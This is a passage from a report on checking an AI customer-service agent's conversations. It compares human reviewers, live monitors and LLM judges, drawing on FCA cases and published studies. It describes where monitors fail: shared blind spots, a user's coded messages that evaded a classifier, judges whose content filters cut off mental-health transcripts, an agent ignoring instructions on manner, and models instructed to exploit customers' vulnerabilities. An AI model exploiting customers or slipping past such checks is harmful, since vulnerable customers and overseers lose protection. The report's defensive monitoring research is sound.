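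There appears to be no official figure for the share of calls that are checked, but the FCA's notices give numbers of calls that allow a rough estimate. If a member of HSBC's staff took 20 calls a day on 20 days a month, four checked calls would be 1% of the month's total. The suppliers' figures are therefore plausible, though nobody seems to have confirmed them.

Checking a low percentage of calls is also less of a problem than it sounds. The precision with which a random sample measures a common fault depends mainly on the number of calls checked, and very little on their share of all calls. The percentage matters much more when the firm wants to find each customer who needs help.

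### The case for human reviewers

People can notice things that aren't on the scoresheet. A reviewer who listens to the bereaved customer's call may hear her answer more and more slowly after turn 4, or agree to the plan in the tone of someone who wants the call to end. The call would still score well on whether the customer agreed, because she said yes. The reviewer can also judge that a call was unkind even though it met every written requirement, and the firm can then improve its standard.

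Reviewers also have the whole conversation, so they can judge a later offer in light of an earlier remark. They don't depend on the agent's technology, so a person who listens to the recording will hear "died" even if the agent's software transcribed it as "tried". People have blind spots, but they are less likely than a second language model to share the agent's. Reviewers lose some of this independence if they read transcripts to save time, or if software writes a summary and suggests a score before they start.

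Small firms have another reason to use human reviewers. A credit union whose agent holds 20 conversations a day could have someone check all of them in three or four hours, without having to buy, test or explain a new system.

But human reviewers get tired and disagree with one another. McKinsey estimates from its early work that manual scoring is 70% to 80% accurate and that a largely automated process could exceed 90%. It gives no source for the manual figure and does not say what it measured accuracy against, which matters because scores are usually checked against another person's judgement. McKinsey also advises firms to test their software's scores against a validation set. A person has to mark that set for questions of fairness or tact, so even a firm that automates its reviews needs some good human reviewers.

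### Lloyds: reviewers who saw the problem and passed the calls

Good reviewers can still fail if they apply a bad standard. In June 2020 the FCA fined three banks in the Lloyds group £64 million for their treatment of mortgage customers in arrears between April 2011 and December 2015. About 367,000 of their customers were in arrears at some point in that period. Call handlers agreed repayment plans without finding out enough about what customers could afford, a failing similar to the invented lender's. Like the HSBC and TSB cases, this one concerns human staff.

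Three groups at Lloyds reviewed calls. Team leaders checked some, and a listening unit outside their chain of command checked more, along with the team leaders' marking. From January 2012, a control team also tested about 20 other calls each month. The written standard was strict, since a call that failed under any of the five headings counted as an unfair outcome.

In October 2011 some managers and risk staff worried that this rule produced "artificially low" results. The conduct risk team replied that a call could count as fair if the customer had received a fair outcome, even if the handler had not followed procedure. The control team then introduced a grade called "Fail – Fair". Reports to senior committees combined these calls with outright passes, so the committees saw a single, high figure for fairness.

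From March to July 2013, reviewers graded 97% to 98% of decisions as fair. (These figures also cover customers with other kinds of debt.) Yet over the same months they recorded that 25% to 30% of call handlers needed to improve their fact-finding. According to notes with the results, handlers were not asking enough questions for anyone to know whether the plan was right. When reviewers could not tell whether an outcome was fair, they graded it as fair.

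Second marking did not correct this, because the second markers reasoned the same way and so could agree with the first markers when both were wrong. In late 2011 the compliance department agreed with 28 of the 30 assessments it rechecked. Three years later the banks reviewed 60 customers' cases. The first reviewers graded every outcome as fair, and two further rounds of checking lowered the share graded fair only to 94%. An outside firm examined the same review and found failings in the affordability assessments in 54 of the 60 cases.

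The FCA raised concerns in January 2014 and in July 2015 required a review by a skilled person. The skilled person drew 100 files at random from customers who had fallen into arrears in 2014 or 2015 and found unfair treatment in 38. In six cases, call handlers missed a vulnerability even though the customer had mentioned something like illness or divorce. One of the six was a widow who had obtained probate over her husband's estate and wanted to make a mortgage payment. The handler could not get authority to take it and told her that "their hands are tied" while she was audibly distressed.

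In July 2017 Lloyds announced refunds of arrears fees, and by March 2020 it expected to pay about £300 million to some 526,000 customers. When the skilled person tested another 200 files in 2017, 12% still showed unfair treatment.

Call sampling caused none of this harm, and sampling too few calls was not the main problem. Checking every call by the same method would have produced far more wrong grades, and software would have done no better if Lloyds had kept the same standard and reporting. The invented lender should therefore count "we cannot tell whether she could afford it" as a failure and report it separately.

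It also mattered whether reviewers checked single contacts or a customer's whole history. Until January 2015 Lloyds tested single contacts, so it could not tell how a customer had fared over months of calls, letters and fees. HSBC's own compliance team reported the same weakness in the bank's call checks in January 2018, and HSBC promptly told the FCA. In TSB's monthly tests of single contacts from 2016 to 2019, 87% to 98% of outcomes were rated fair. The skilled person found that a single contact, such as a call or a letter, contributed to 45% of the unfair cases. Better checks of single contacts could therefore have caught many of these cases, but others would have come to light only when someone reviewed the customer's whole history.

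In all three cases, a later review also revealed how customers had fared. Reviewers read complete files, asked whether the outcome was fair and reported the answer without softening it. The cases support after-the-fact review that is done well, and they show how long harm can continue without it.

### Reviewing every finished transcript

Automated review uses largely the same kinds of detectors as live monitoring, and language models can also answer the questions on a human reviewer's scoresheet. One example, from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, is whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. Google Cloud's Quality AI scores conversations handled by both human staff and virtual agents, so a firm could compare the two on the same questions.

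The main difference is that checks can take longer, because no caller is waiting for a reply. If each transcript takes a minute, the invented lender can check all 10,000 in eight hours overnight by running only about 21 checks at once. In that minute, a large language model can read the whole call, compare it with the lender's policy, look for the passage that supports its conclusion and reconsider. The lender could also use two different models and have a person review the calls on which they disagree.

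The software also has a record of the whole call, which makes it much easier to judge omissions, such as a failure to ask about the bereaved customer's circumstances. A live monitor might wrongly flag an agent that books a plan too early, but a check after the call can take into account that the agent realised the mistake two turns later and cancelled the plan.

The lender can then add its own records. McKinsey advises firms to separate questions that software can answer using only the conversation from those that need other data. A transcript may show that the agent promised to stop a payment, while the payment system shows that the agent never did. Account records can reveal that the customer's branch already knew about the death, that the first payment bounced or that she rang again the next day in tears. Software could join one customer's calls, letters and payments into the kind of history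 that the FCA criticised Lloyds and TSB for lacking. Some of these records arrive weeks later, so the lender may want to review the same conversation twice, once overnight and again when it knows how the plan went.

Stored transcripts also let the lender check for faults it did not know about when the conversations took place. If it discovers in June that its agent mishandles carers, it can search every conversation since January for the same fault and contact the affected customers. A live monitor could have caught those earlier cases only if it had already been set up to detect the fault. Searching the transcripts could also make redress more accurate. Lloyds refunded arrears fees whether or not a customer had suffered an unfair outcome, which was generous but also avoided having to judge each case.

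Checking conversations after they end depends on good records. The skilled person at Lloyds found record-keeping failings in 26 of the 100 files, including missing call recordings. A lender that keeps transcripts but not the agent's bookings, or cannot link two calls from the same customer, loses much of the benefit.

### Finding patterns across conversations

Software that groups similar conversations can help a firm find problems it did not know to look for. A scoresheet misses these because it covers only the faults that somebody thought to ask about.

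Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. Clio analyzed large numbers of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models in four steps. First, a language model briefly described features of each conversation, such as its topic and what the user wanted. The system then converted these descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and grouped the descriptions whose lists were most alike. Next, a model gave each group a title and a summary that left out private details. Finally, the system arranged the groups into broader categories that an analyst could explore.

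Grouping conversations can reveal problems that are invisible in any one of them. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The conversations did not appear to break Anthropic's rules individually, but their similarity exposed the network.

Similar tools are now sold to contact centres. Google Cloud says that Quality AI can identify themes that are growing over time and topics on which customers are less satisfied than average. If the invented lender grouped its arrears calls, it might find a few dozen in which customers mention unopened post and the agent offers to resend a letter. Each reply is helpful enough by itself, but the pattern suggests that the agent treats a possible sign of distress as a problem with the post.

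Grouping can miss a problem that the first description leaves out. If the description of the bereaved customer's call reads "customer agrees repayment plan", the software will group it with thousands of calls that had no problems, and her remark will go unnoticed. Rare shortfalls scattered across many topics may never form a group. Grouping is better for discovering a new kind of problem than for finding every instance of it. Once the lender knows what to look for, it can add a question to the scoresheet and search all the transcripts again.

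### An audit of an agent against its own instructions

There is little published evidence on how well such a review works on a deployed agent, and the most detailed comes from outside customer service. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper for a human-computer interaction conference, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited an agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones.

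The conversations came from a randomised trial in 2025. Over four days, some participants discussed their plans with the agent while others answered nearly the same questions in a survey form. The researchers ran the trial first with students, then rewrote the agent's instructions and ran it again with a national sample from the United States. In the second, larger run, participants who had used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had filled in the form. To find out why, Nepal and colleagues went through all 17,930 turns in the transcripts, which came from 687 sessions with 185 people.

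Two people independently marked the same 200 turns, recording details such as whether the agent had praised the participant, challenged them or pressed them to decide. The researchers then tested four language models on the turns where both people agreed. For each question, they accepted a model only if its agreement with those marks, measured by kappa, was within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. They set this rule before looking at any scores. Two models qualified, and between them they marked the whole collection.

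The table compares some of the agent's instructions with its behaviour.

| Instruction | Trial | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies complied |
| Do not be overly agreeable or approve of everything automatically | Second | It praised or reassured the participant in 51.7% of replies |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | It challenged the participant in 1.2% of replies |
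| Ask only one question at a time | First | 39% of replies asked for two or more separate answers |
| Get at least 15 responses in each session | First | 7% of sessions reached 15 |

The instruction to challenge participants seems to have had no effect, because the agent challenged them just as rarely in the first trial, without the instruction. More than half of the participants in the second trial never received a challenge. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the rules the agent followed were ones anyone could check from the text, and that it ignored rules about manner. They acknowledge that the agent also broke some easily checked rules, as the last two rows show.

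This is a problem for a lender that tells its agent to "be sensitive to vulnerable customers" and assumes that it will be. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing instructions that a reviewer can verify, and then verifying them. The lender could tell its agent that when a customer mentions a death, illness or loss of income, it must ask how the customer's circumstances have changed before offering a plan. The agent might still not ask, but the lender could count how often that happened.

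The audit also gives a reason to check for more than departures from the agent's instructions. The only behaviour the researchers could link to a worse result was one the instructions called for. Each activity directed the agent to get participants to settle on a goal, an obstacle or a plan. When participants hesitated, the agent almost always asked again, and the commitments that followed were weaker than others. Participants whom the agent pressed more often ended the second trial with more doubt about their careers, even after adjustment for their initial doubt (standardised effect 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36).

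That link is tentative. It was the only one of 32 results to remain significant after correction for multiple testing, it rests on 107 people, and the first trial did not confirm it. Agents also repeat questions to people who hesitate, so hesitation may explain both the pressure and the doubt. Even so, an agent can follow its instructions and serve people badly, and a review that only checks whether it followed them will pass it. Lloyds had a similar problem when team leaders checked whether calls followed the bank's script. A lender whose agent must get a promise to pay on every call should probably look at what happens to customers who are asked twice.

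The audit less clearly shows a need to review every conversation. Anyone who read 20 transcripts would notice a fault that appears in half of all replies, or a behaviour missing from 99% of them. The problem here was that researchers running trials of conversational agents have rarely examined the transcripts systematically. Full coverage did help with finer questions. The researchers could link each person's conversations to their survey answers, and could see that the agent kept to its length limit in 82% of replies early in a session but only 62% after the fifteenth turn.

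The results also call for caution because the study used one model, one topic and participants from one country, and the instructions and participants changed between the two trials. The two people who marked the sample agreed poorly about what counted as a challenge, with a kappa of 0.34. The chosen model scored 0.85 on that question, but it was scored only on turns where the two people had agreed. Those turns exclude the hardest cases, so the higher figure does not show that the model judges better than people.

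Nepal and colleagues conclude from the audit that an agent should ask for a decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. They suggest checking each reply against this rule before the agent sends it, so a live monitor would enforce a rule that came from reading finished conversations.

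## Whether monitors recognise a missed vulnerability or a breach

Live monitoring and later review can both fail when the software or the reviewer has the relevant words but does not recognise the shortfall. The invented lender could analyse every call within a second and still fail to identify the bereaved customer if its software takes turn 4 for a remark about the post. How often this happens depends heavily on the kind of shortfall.

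### What makes a shortfall easy or hard to recognise

Monitors can recognise a failure most easily when the agent omits a required statement. Suppose the lender's agent must tell every customer in arrears where to get free debt advice. The duty applies to every such call, the wording hardly varies, and the finished transcript shows whether the agent complied. Other failures lack at least one of these features.

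| Shortfall | What the monitor has to work out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out a required statement | Whether the statement appears | Very little once the call is over |
| The agent ignores a hint of distress | Whether an ordinary remark points to trouble | Hints have no fixed wording, and people read them differently |
| The agent never asks about income before agreeing a plan | Whether the duty applied, and whether anything the agent said counts as asking | No sentence in the transcript contains the fault |
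| The agent gives advice that is wrong only for this customer | Whether the advice suits her circumstances | The deciding facts may be in other records, or nowhere |

The last row is the most difficult case. If the customer's wages have stopped but she hasn't mentioned it, even an expert with the full transcript can't tell that a plan of £80 a month is wrong for her. The lender needs her account records, or a rule that the agent must ask about her income.

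People also apply vague standards inconsistently. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a study of simulated consultations for medical students, had two people rate each of 12 dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their agreement, on a measure read much like kappa, was 0.13 for naturalness and slightly below zero for fluency and coherence. Checklists gave more consistent results. When GPT-4o mini marked 67 recorded consultations against the examination's scoring scheme, its agreement with human evaluators was 0.41 overall, and 0.85 for consultations that involved only a patient and no documents. The samples are small, but they suggest that checkable standards, which Nepal and colleagues recommend for an agent's instructions, also make marking more consistent. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), on automated compliance monitoring, breaks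 broad principles into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response triggers an irreversible action without a human check.

### Two customers and three kinds of detector

Unlike the bereaved customer, who says that her husband has died, a second invented customer doesn't mention any vulnerability. He asks the lender to ring only before four, "because she's home after that", and says he would rather not get letters. He might have a partner who controls his money, he might be hiding the debt, or his daughter might need him after school. The agent notes the calling time and moves on to a repayment plan.

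A keyword list that includes "died" will find the first customer, but no sensible list will find the second. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), a paper on uses in financial services, gives an example list for spotting possible unfair treatment in bank conversations, which includes "unfair", "misleading", "cheated" and "took advantage of me". Such a list picks out customers who already believe the bank has wronged them, and neither of these two customers believes that.

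A classifier should recognise the bereavement if its training examples included enough deaths. It will recognise the second customer's hint only if it has learned from people who spoke as indirectly about a controlling partner. A language model with a written policy on financial abuse is the most likely to recognise his hint, but it may also flag customers who simply prefer a morning call.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared similar detectors on a related fault, in which an assistant uses a customer's vulnerability to push an option. They asked 15 language models for advice in 540 everyday situations, then told each model to promote the option it had not recommended. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money chooses between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. One model had recommended the refund 20 times out of 20, but when told to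 promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

The detectors had to distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation to push an option from replies that pushed an option without doing so. The test replies were split evenly between the two kinds, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Statistical methods based on single words and word pairs | 62–64% |
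| Classifiers trained for the task, reading only the reply | 79% |
| The same classifiers, also reading the customer's message | 82–83% |
| Small general language models with no training for the task | 52–53% |
| GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash with no training for the task | 62% |

Language models may still be suited to this work despite the low scores in the last two rows. Jiang and colleagues took their correct answers from two other language models, which were given the option the company wanted to promote and assessed each reply sentence by sentence. Two people separately labelled 300 replies. On the 252 where they agreed, which leave out the replies that people found hardest, the models' joint answer matched theirs 96% of the time. A precise question and the right background seem to matter more than the model's size.

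The customer's message is part of that background. The researchers reversed what the customer disclosed, for example changing "money is extremely tight" to "money is not an issue", and kept the replies whose correct label changed. On these 4,226 replies, a classifier that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both messages was right 96% of the time. The lender's monitor will therefore do badly on advice that is wrong only for a particular customer unless it also reads that customer's message.

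The test was easier than the lender's task in one important way, because each simulated customer stated the vulnerability outright in a single message. The results therefore cannot show how any detector would handle a customer who only hints at a vulnerability, such as the man who wants his calls before four.

### Automated judges against known answers and trained people

A judge is a language model that assesses another system's work. One way to test a judge is to plant faults, so the right answers are known. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *CompliBench* with 318 simulated contact-centre conversations in healthcare, insurance and air travel. They replaced some of the agent's instructions with wrong ones and let it talk to a simulated customer. They then gave the judge the correct rules and asked it to identify, for each reply, which rule applied and whether the agent had broken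 it. Conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

The table gives the range across the three industries. A sound reply counts as correct only if the judge also named the right rule.

| Judge | Violations flagged (recall) | Sound replies marked correctly | Conversations marked without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
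| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

Newer versions of the commercial models may well do better, but the kinds of mistake will probably change less than the scores. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5's most common error was matching a reply to the wrong rule. It also tended to be too strict with sound replies, for instance insisting on exact wording where the rule allowed a paraphrase, and too lenient with real violations. In healthcare, 31 of its 117 misses came from overlooking evidence, including steps that the agent had plainly skipped, such as asking for a document. In air travel, 25 of its 62 misses came from accepting a substitute for the required action, such as carrying on the conversation when the rule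 required a transfer to a person. A judge that accepts substitutes in this way might pass "I'm sorry to hear that" as an adequate response to the bereaved customer.

The test is harder than monitoring ordinary traffic because Yang and colleagues searched for violations that an automated judge had missed, but it is also easier because every violation broke an explicit written rule and was visible in the text.

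Comparisons with trained reviewers give more mixed results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and three trained people score 242 conversations between voice agents and retail or telecom customers. The people spent roughly half an hour on each conversation. The models and the people gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, and differed most on safety. On two measures, one about irreversible actions, the human scores were three to six times the models' in telecom and up to 1.8 times in retail. Singh and colleagues interpret this as people recording more safety events than the models did.

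The study compared average scores for groups of conversations, not scores for individual conversations, so an automated judge could match the human average while flagging entirely different conversations. The study is a good reason to distrust automated safety scores, but a lender can't use it to estimate recall or false alarms.

Human agreement also varies with the question. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of 54 language models as judges, found an average kappa of 0.80 between people on 1,994 items, none of which were customer-service conversations. In the work by Jiang and colleagues, two people reached 0.90 on whether a reply pushed an option but only 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. Automated judges agree well with people when the criteria are specific. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue systems against separate written criteria for each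 task, the judges' kappa with people ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 over 1,712 marks.

Compared with these studies, McKinsey offers little evidence for its estimate that automated scoring could exceed 90% accuracy. Its only example is an unnamed financial company that it says passed 90% "across key quality parameters", and it gives no sample size or method. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare faults. Software that never flagged anything would correctly classify 9,950 of the lender's 10,000 daily conversations, an accuracy of 99.5%, but would find no missed vulnerabilities.

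### Ash: a judge tested on real conversations

The most useful test on real conversations is in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which studied Ash, a mental-health support agent. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. They had a language model check each finished conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a flag only if it found a possible risk at least three times.

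Clinicians who did not know the judge's answers then reviewed 600 random conversations and found a real risk in six. The judge had flagged all six and also five of the other 594, which gives a recall of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and a precision of 55%. With only six real cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%.

These are the best results from any study here that used real conversations. The clinicians provide a fairly firm standard, since they agreed with each other on 332 of 343 conversations in the wider audit. But the judge only had to recognise a risk, and recognising a missed vulnerability also means noticing that the agent failed to respond to it. This sample cannot show how well the judge would do that, because Ash responded properly in all six cases by giving the user details of crisis services. People may also speak more plainly about suicide to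 a mental-health agent than about money trouble to a lender.

An earlier pilot with Ash shows that a monitor can miss cases even when a sample check finds no misses. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, report that Ash's safety classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions and that clinicians confirmed all 76. A check of 1,200 randomly chosen sessions found no missed crisis messages. When a random sample of n sessions contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.25%, or about 19 missed sessions across the pilot. If the classifiers did miss 19, their recall would be 80%. The pilot also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts serious enough to need immediate referral.

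### False alarms when shortfalls are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare enough. The invented lender has 50 missed vulnerabilities in 10,000 conversations a day. If its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, it flags 40 of the 50 real cases and 199 of the 9,950 sound conversations. Staff receive 239 flags, 40 of them real, for a precision of about 17%.

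In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows what different changes would do for the lender.

| Change to the monitor | Flags a day | Real cases among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 40 | 17% |
| Recall rises to 95% | 247 | 48 | 19% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.4% | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| It checks only the 1,000 arrears calls, which contain 40 of the 50 cases | 51 | 32 | 63% |
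| A second check removes 90% of the false flags and 10% of the real ones | 56 | 36 | 64% |

Better recall finds more customers but hardly changes the quality of the flags. Fewer false alarms make a large difference, and so does looking where the problem is more common, although the arrears-only monitor gives up on the ten cases elsewhere. With the 0.8% false-alarm rate from the Ash study and perfect recall, the lender's precision would be 37%. (The lender can also use known error rates to correct its estimate of how common the problem is.)

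Test-set scores can therefore mislead. Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, report an F1 score of 90.13% for their detector, FinSec, 6 to 14 points above the methods they compared it with. F1 combines precision and recall, and precision depends on the share of test conversations that are faulty. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 90% if half the test conversations were faulty. At the invented lender, the same detector would raise 1,040 flags a day, of which 45 would be correct.

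A monitor that checks every reply has many chances to be wrong in a single call, so it wrongly flags a larger share of calls than of replies. If a call contains 17 agent replies and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound replies, it will wrongly flag about 16% of sound calls, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the rate for calls at 2%, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.12% of sound replies. A supplier can therefore report an excellent rate for single replies even though the monitor produces more false flags than staff can handle.

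Snowflake, a data software company, has published a review of sessions flagged by its detector for people misusing AI agents to attack computer systems. These were internal sessions, not customer conversations. Of the 610 flagged, reviewers confirmed 21 (3.4%) as misuse, classed two as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context and found that 561 were authorised work. If all 28 uncertain sessions were also misuse, precision would be 8%. Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in production. They also do not show how much misuse the detector missed, because reviewers looked only at sessions it had flagged.

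Most of the false alarms came from legitimate tasks that resembled attacks, such as security reviews and permission checks. The lender would get similar false alarms from customers who mention a death from ten years ago, or whose bereavement a colleague dealt with last week.

Snowflake's remedy was to add context. In a separate account, it describes a two-stage monitor whose second check also uses people's roles and permissions. In a trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to test security, the system at first found something suspicious about every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took their authorised work into account. Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 internal agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. It gives no recall figure, so the system may raise few alerts partly because it misses incidents. For the lender, useful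 context would include account notes, earlier calls and any support already in place.

### What a live monitor loses by not knowing the ending

Yang et al., Singh et al. and Stamatis et al. all gave their judges finished conversations, so their figures describe overnight review better than live monitoring. At turn 5 of the bereaved customer's call, the agent may still ask about her circumstances later. A live monitor that flags such calls immediately will raise some false alarms, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late to stop the plan.

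The Ash audit allows a rough comparison between the app's built-in safety classifier and a separate judge that researchers ran afterwards. Across 20,000 conversations, the judge flagged 800, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians checked the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases that the judge found, assuming all 456 were real.

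One user explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as self-harm, and colours stood for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it. A monitor can recognise the risk in such a message only if the earlier explanation is in its window.

Part of the gap, though, may come from the type of detector. The classifier compares numerical representations of meaning, while the judge is a language model that assesses each conversation four times. To isolate the effect of timing, the lender could cut finished transcripts off after each turn and run the same detector on each partial transcript. It would record when the first flag appeared and how many flags turned out to be wrong in light of the full call.

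### Transcription errors and unequal accuracy

On phone calls, a detector can recognise only the signs of vulnerability that the transcription preserves. Suppose it recognises 84% of the signs that are transcribed correctly. If transcription preserves 95% of the signs from one group of customers and 80% from another, perhaps because of an accent, the detector catches 80% of all signs from the first group and 67% from the second. If the second group is small, the lender's overall figure will hardly show the difference. These numbers are invented, but any lender can measure its own by having people check transcripts against recordings from each group.

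Language models also seem too forgiving about the effects of transcription errors. Singh and colleagues had models and human reviewers score whether voice agents achieved the customer's goal despite mishearing something. The models' scores were about four to nine times the human scores in telecom, and 1.5 to 2.6 times in retail. The human reviewers compared each conversation with an ideal version and marked every transcription error. They disagreed with each other more on this measure than on any other, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

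Detectors can do worse for vulnerable customers even when the text is perfect. On replies from the open models they tested, Jiang and colleagues found that their classifiers missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% for otherwise identical customers who had said the opposite, for instance that money was no problem. The researchers suggest that kind and exploitative replies share many words because both mention the customer's situation. Unfamiliar phrasing from the customer lowered performance further.

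Irrelevant details can also affect the result. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* gives an example in which a language model reached opposite verdicts on two conversations that differed only in the agent's name, one a woman's and the other a man's. The lender could run the same test on customers' names by swapping them in a few thousand transcripts and counting how many flags change.

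### Blind spots that a monitor shares with the agent

Suppose that 1,000 of the lender's customers give a sign of vulnerability each day, and the agent misses 50. A judge that recognises 95% of all signs also misses 50. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's, it will catch 47 or 48 of the signs the agent missed. If it misses the same 50, it will catch none of them, but its recall on a general test will still be 95%. The lender should therefore test its judge on calls that the agent got wrong, because a collection of typical bereavement calls will contain mostly signs that the agent already handles.

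Researchers have designed studies to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. *Audio MultiChallenge* did not use the models under test as judges, because language models tend to favour their own work. In *Audit tools of the trade*, a study of coding agents, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of three judges from model families they were not testing. The judges agreed moderately well, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a measure comparable to kappa. Disagreements between judges help identify conversations that a person should review, but even when the judges agree, all three may have missed the same thing.

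Different judges can also apply different standards. Hull and colleagues had two models from different companies rate how concerning Ash's behaviour was in the same 90 simulated conversations, on a scale from 1 to 10. One model's ratings averaged 1.39 and the other's 2.47. They broadly agreed on the ranking, since both rated Ash as safer than a typical general chatbot. But a lender that flagged everything above 2 would get very different numbers of flags from the two models.

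Systems built on different principles seem more likely to catch each other's misses. Ash's classifier missed 80 risky conversations, but the agent offered crisis resources in 77 of them, leaving three that both missed.

Some judges also refuse to read upsetting or dangerous material. Slater and colleagues turned to their panel after their first choice, Claude Sonnet 5, refused too often. Hull and colleagues found that a content filter on one route to GPT-5.2 cut its answers short on mental-health transcripts. A call could therefore go unmarked because the caller mentions suicide. Snowflake records errors and empty answers as failures, never as harmless sessions. The lender would be wise to have a person review any call its judge could not mark.

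### Training a detector for one company's customers

Training on relevant examples has produced the largest measured improvement. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 examples from simulated airline conversations, and its recall rose from 26–32% to 87–89%. The improvement carried over to healthcare and insurance, which were not in the training data. The trained model had higher recall than GPT-5 in all three industries, although Gemini 3 Pro still found more violations.

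Classifiers do worse on new kinds of vulnerability than on new industries. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on three kinds of disclosure and tested them on a fourth. These classifiers scored a random exploitative reply above a random acceptable one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Classifiers trained on the same number of examples spread over all four kinds did so 84% of the time. The lender cannot assume that a detector trained on bereavement and illness will recognise financial abuse.

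Having the judge mark each conversation several times is a cheaper way to cut false alarms. In the first half of the Ash audit, the judge flagged 576 conversations at least once in four attempts, but only 258 at least three times. Those 258 included all three conversations in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources, so requiring three flags would have removed more than half of the flagged conversations without losing a known failure. Jiang and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging customers who mention distress or money worries. They did not test this, and it would raise more false alarms.

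The lender's main obstacle may be a shortage of real examples. If its staff find about one missed vulnerability in the 200 calls they sample at random each day, they would need roughly three months to collect 100. Risk-weighted selection would be faster but would turn up few unfamiliar kinds of remark.

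## Coverage: how many harms each method finds

A method finds a shortfall only if it checks the conversation and recognises the problem. Nominal coverage is the share of conversations that a method checks, while effective coverage is the share of real shortfalls that it finds. When a firm checks all its conversations or a random selection, effective coverage equals nominal coverage multiplied by recall.

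### Looking for the same 50 customers in different ways

The invented lender's agent misses a vulnerability in 50 of each day's 10,000 conversations. If reviewers check a random 200 (2%), their sample will include an average of one of those 50 a day. With a recall of 80%, they will find an average of 0.8 a day, or about four every five days. Software that checks every conversation with the same recall will find an average of 40 a day.

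For a risk-weighted selection, effective coverage is recall multiplied by the share of all shortfalls that fall within the selection, rather than by the share of calls selected, because the selected calls contain disproportionately many shortfalls. The table again assumes that the 1,000 arrears calls contain 40 of the 50 missed vulnerabilities, and that the lender's software flags 239 calls a day, 40 of them correctly.

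| What the lender checks each day | Missed vulnerabilities in the selection | Found at 80% recall | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check 200 random calls | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| People check 200 random arrears calls | 8 | 6.4 | 13% |
| People check 200 of the 239 calls that software flags | 33.5 | 26.8 | 54% |
| Software checks all 10,000 calls | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The fifty-fold difference between the first and last rows comes from coverage, not speed. Even a poor detector that recognised only one in five missed vulnerabilities would find ten a day, and the random sample would find more only if the detector's recall fell below 1.6%.

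Choosing better calls makes a big difference too. Reviewers who stick to arrears calls find eight times as many cases for the same work.

The figure of 40 is the number of flags, and a flag helps a customer only if someone or something acts on it. If a live monitor prompts the agent directly, all 40 customers may benefit. If a person has to confirm each flag first, and the lender's staff have time for 200 a day, the third row applies.

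### How long a rare fault can escape a random sample

A lender that wants to know whether its agent has a particular fault doesn't need to find every case. One clear example may be enough. If the fault affects a share p of conversations, a randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is therefore

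1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault in 0.1% of conversations and a week's sample of 1,400, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Cases a day | Chance of a case in one day's 200 calls | Chance of a case in a week's 1,400 calls | Days until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 87% | Almost 100% | 2 |
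| 0.5% | 50 | 63% | 99.9% | 3 |
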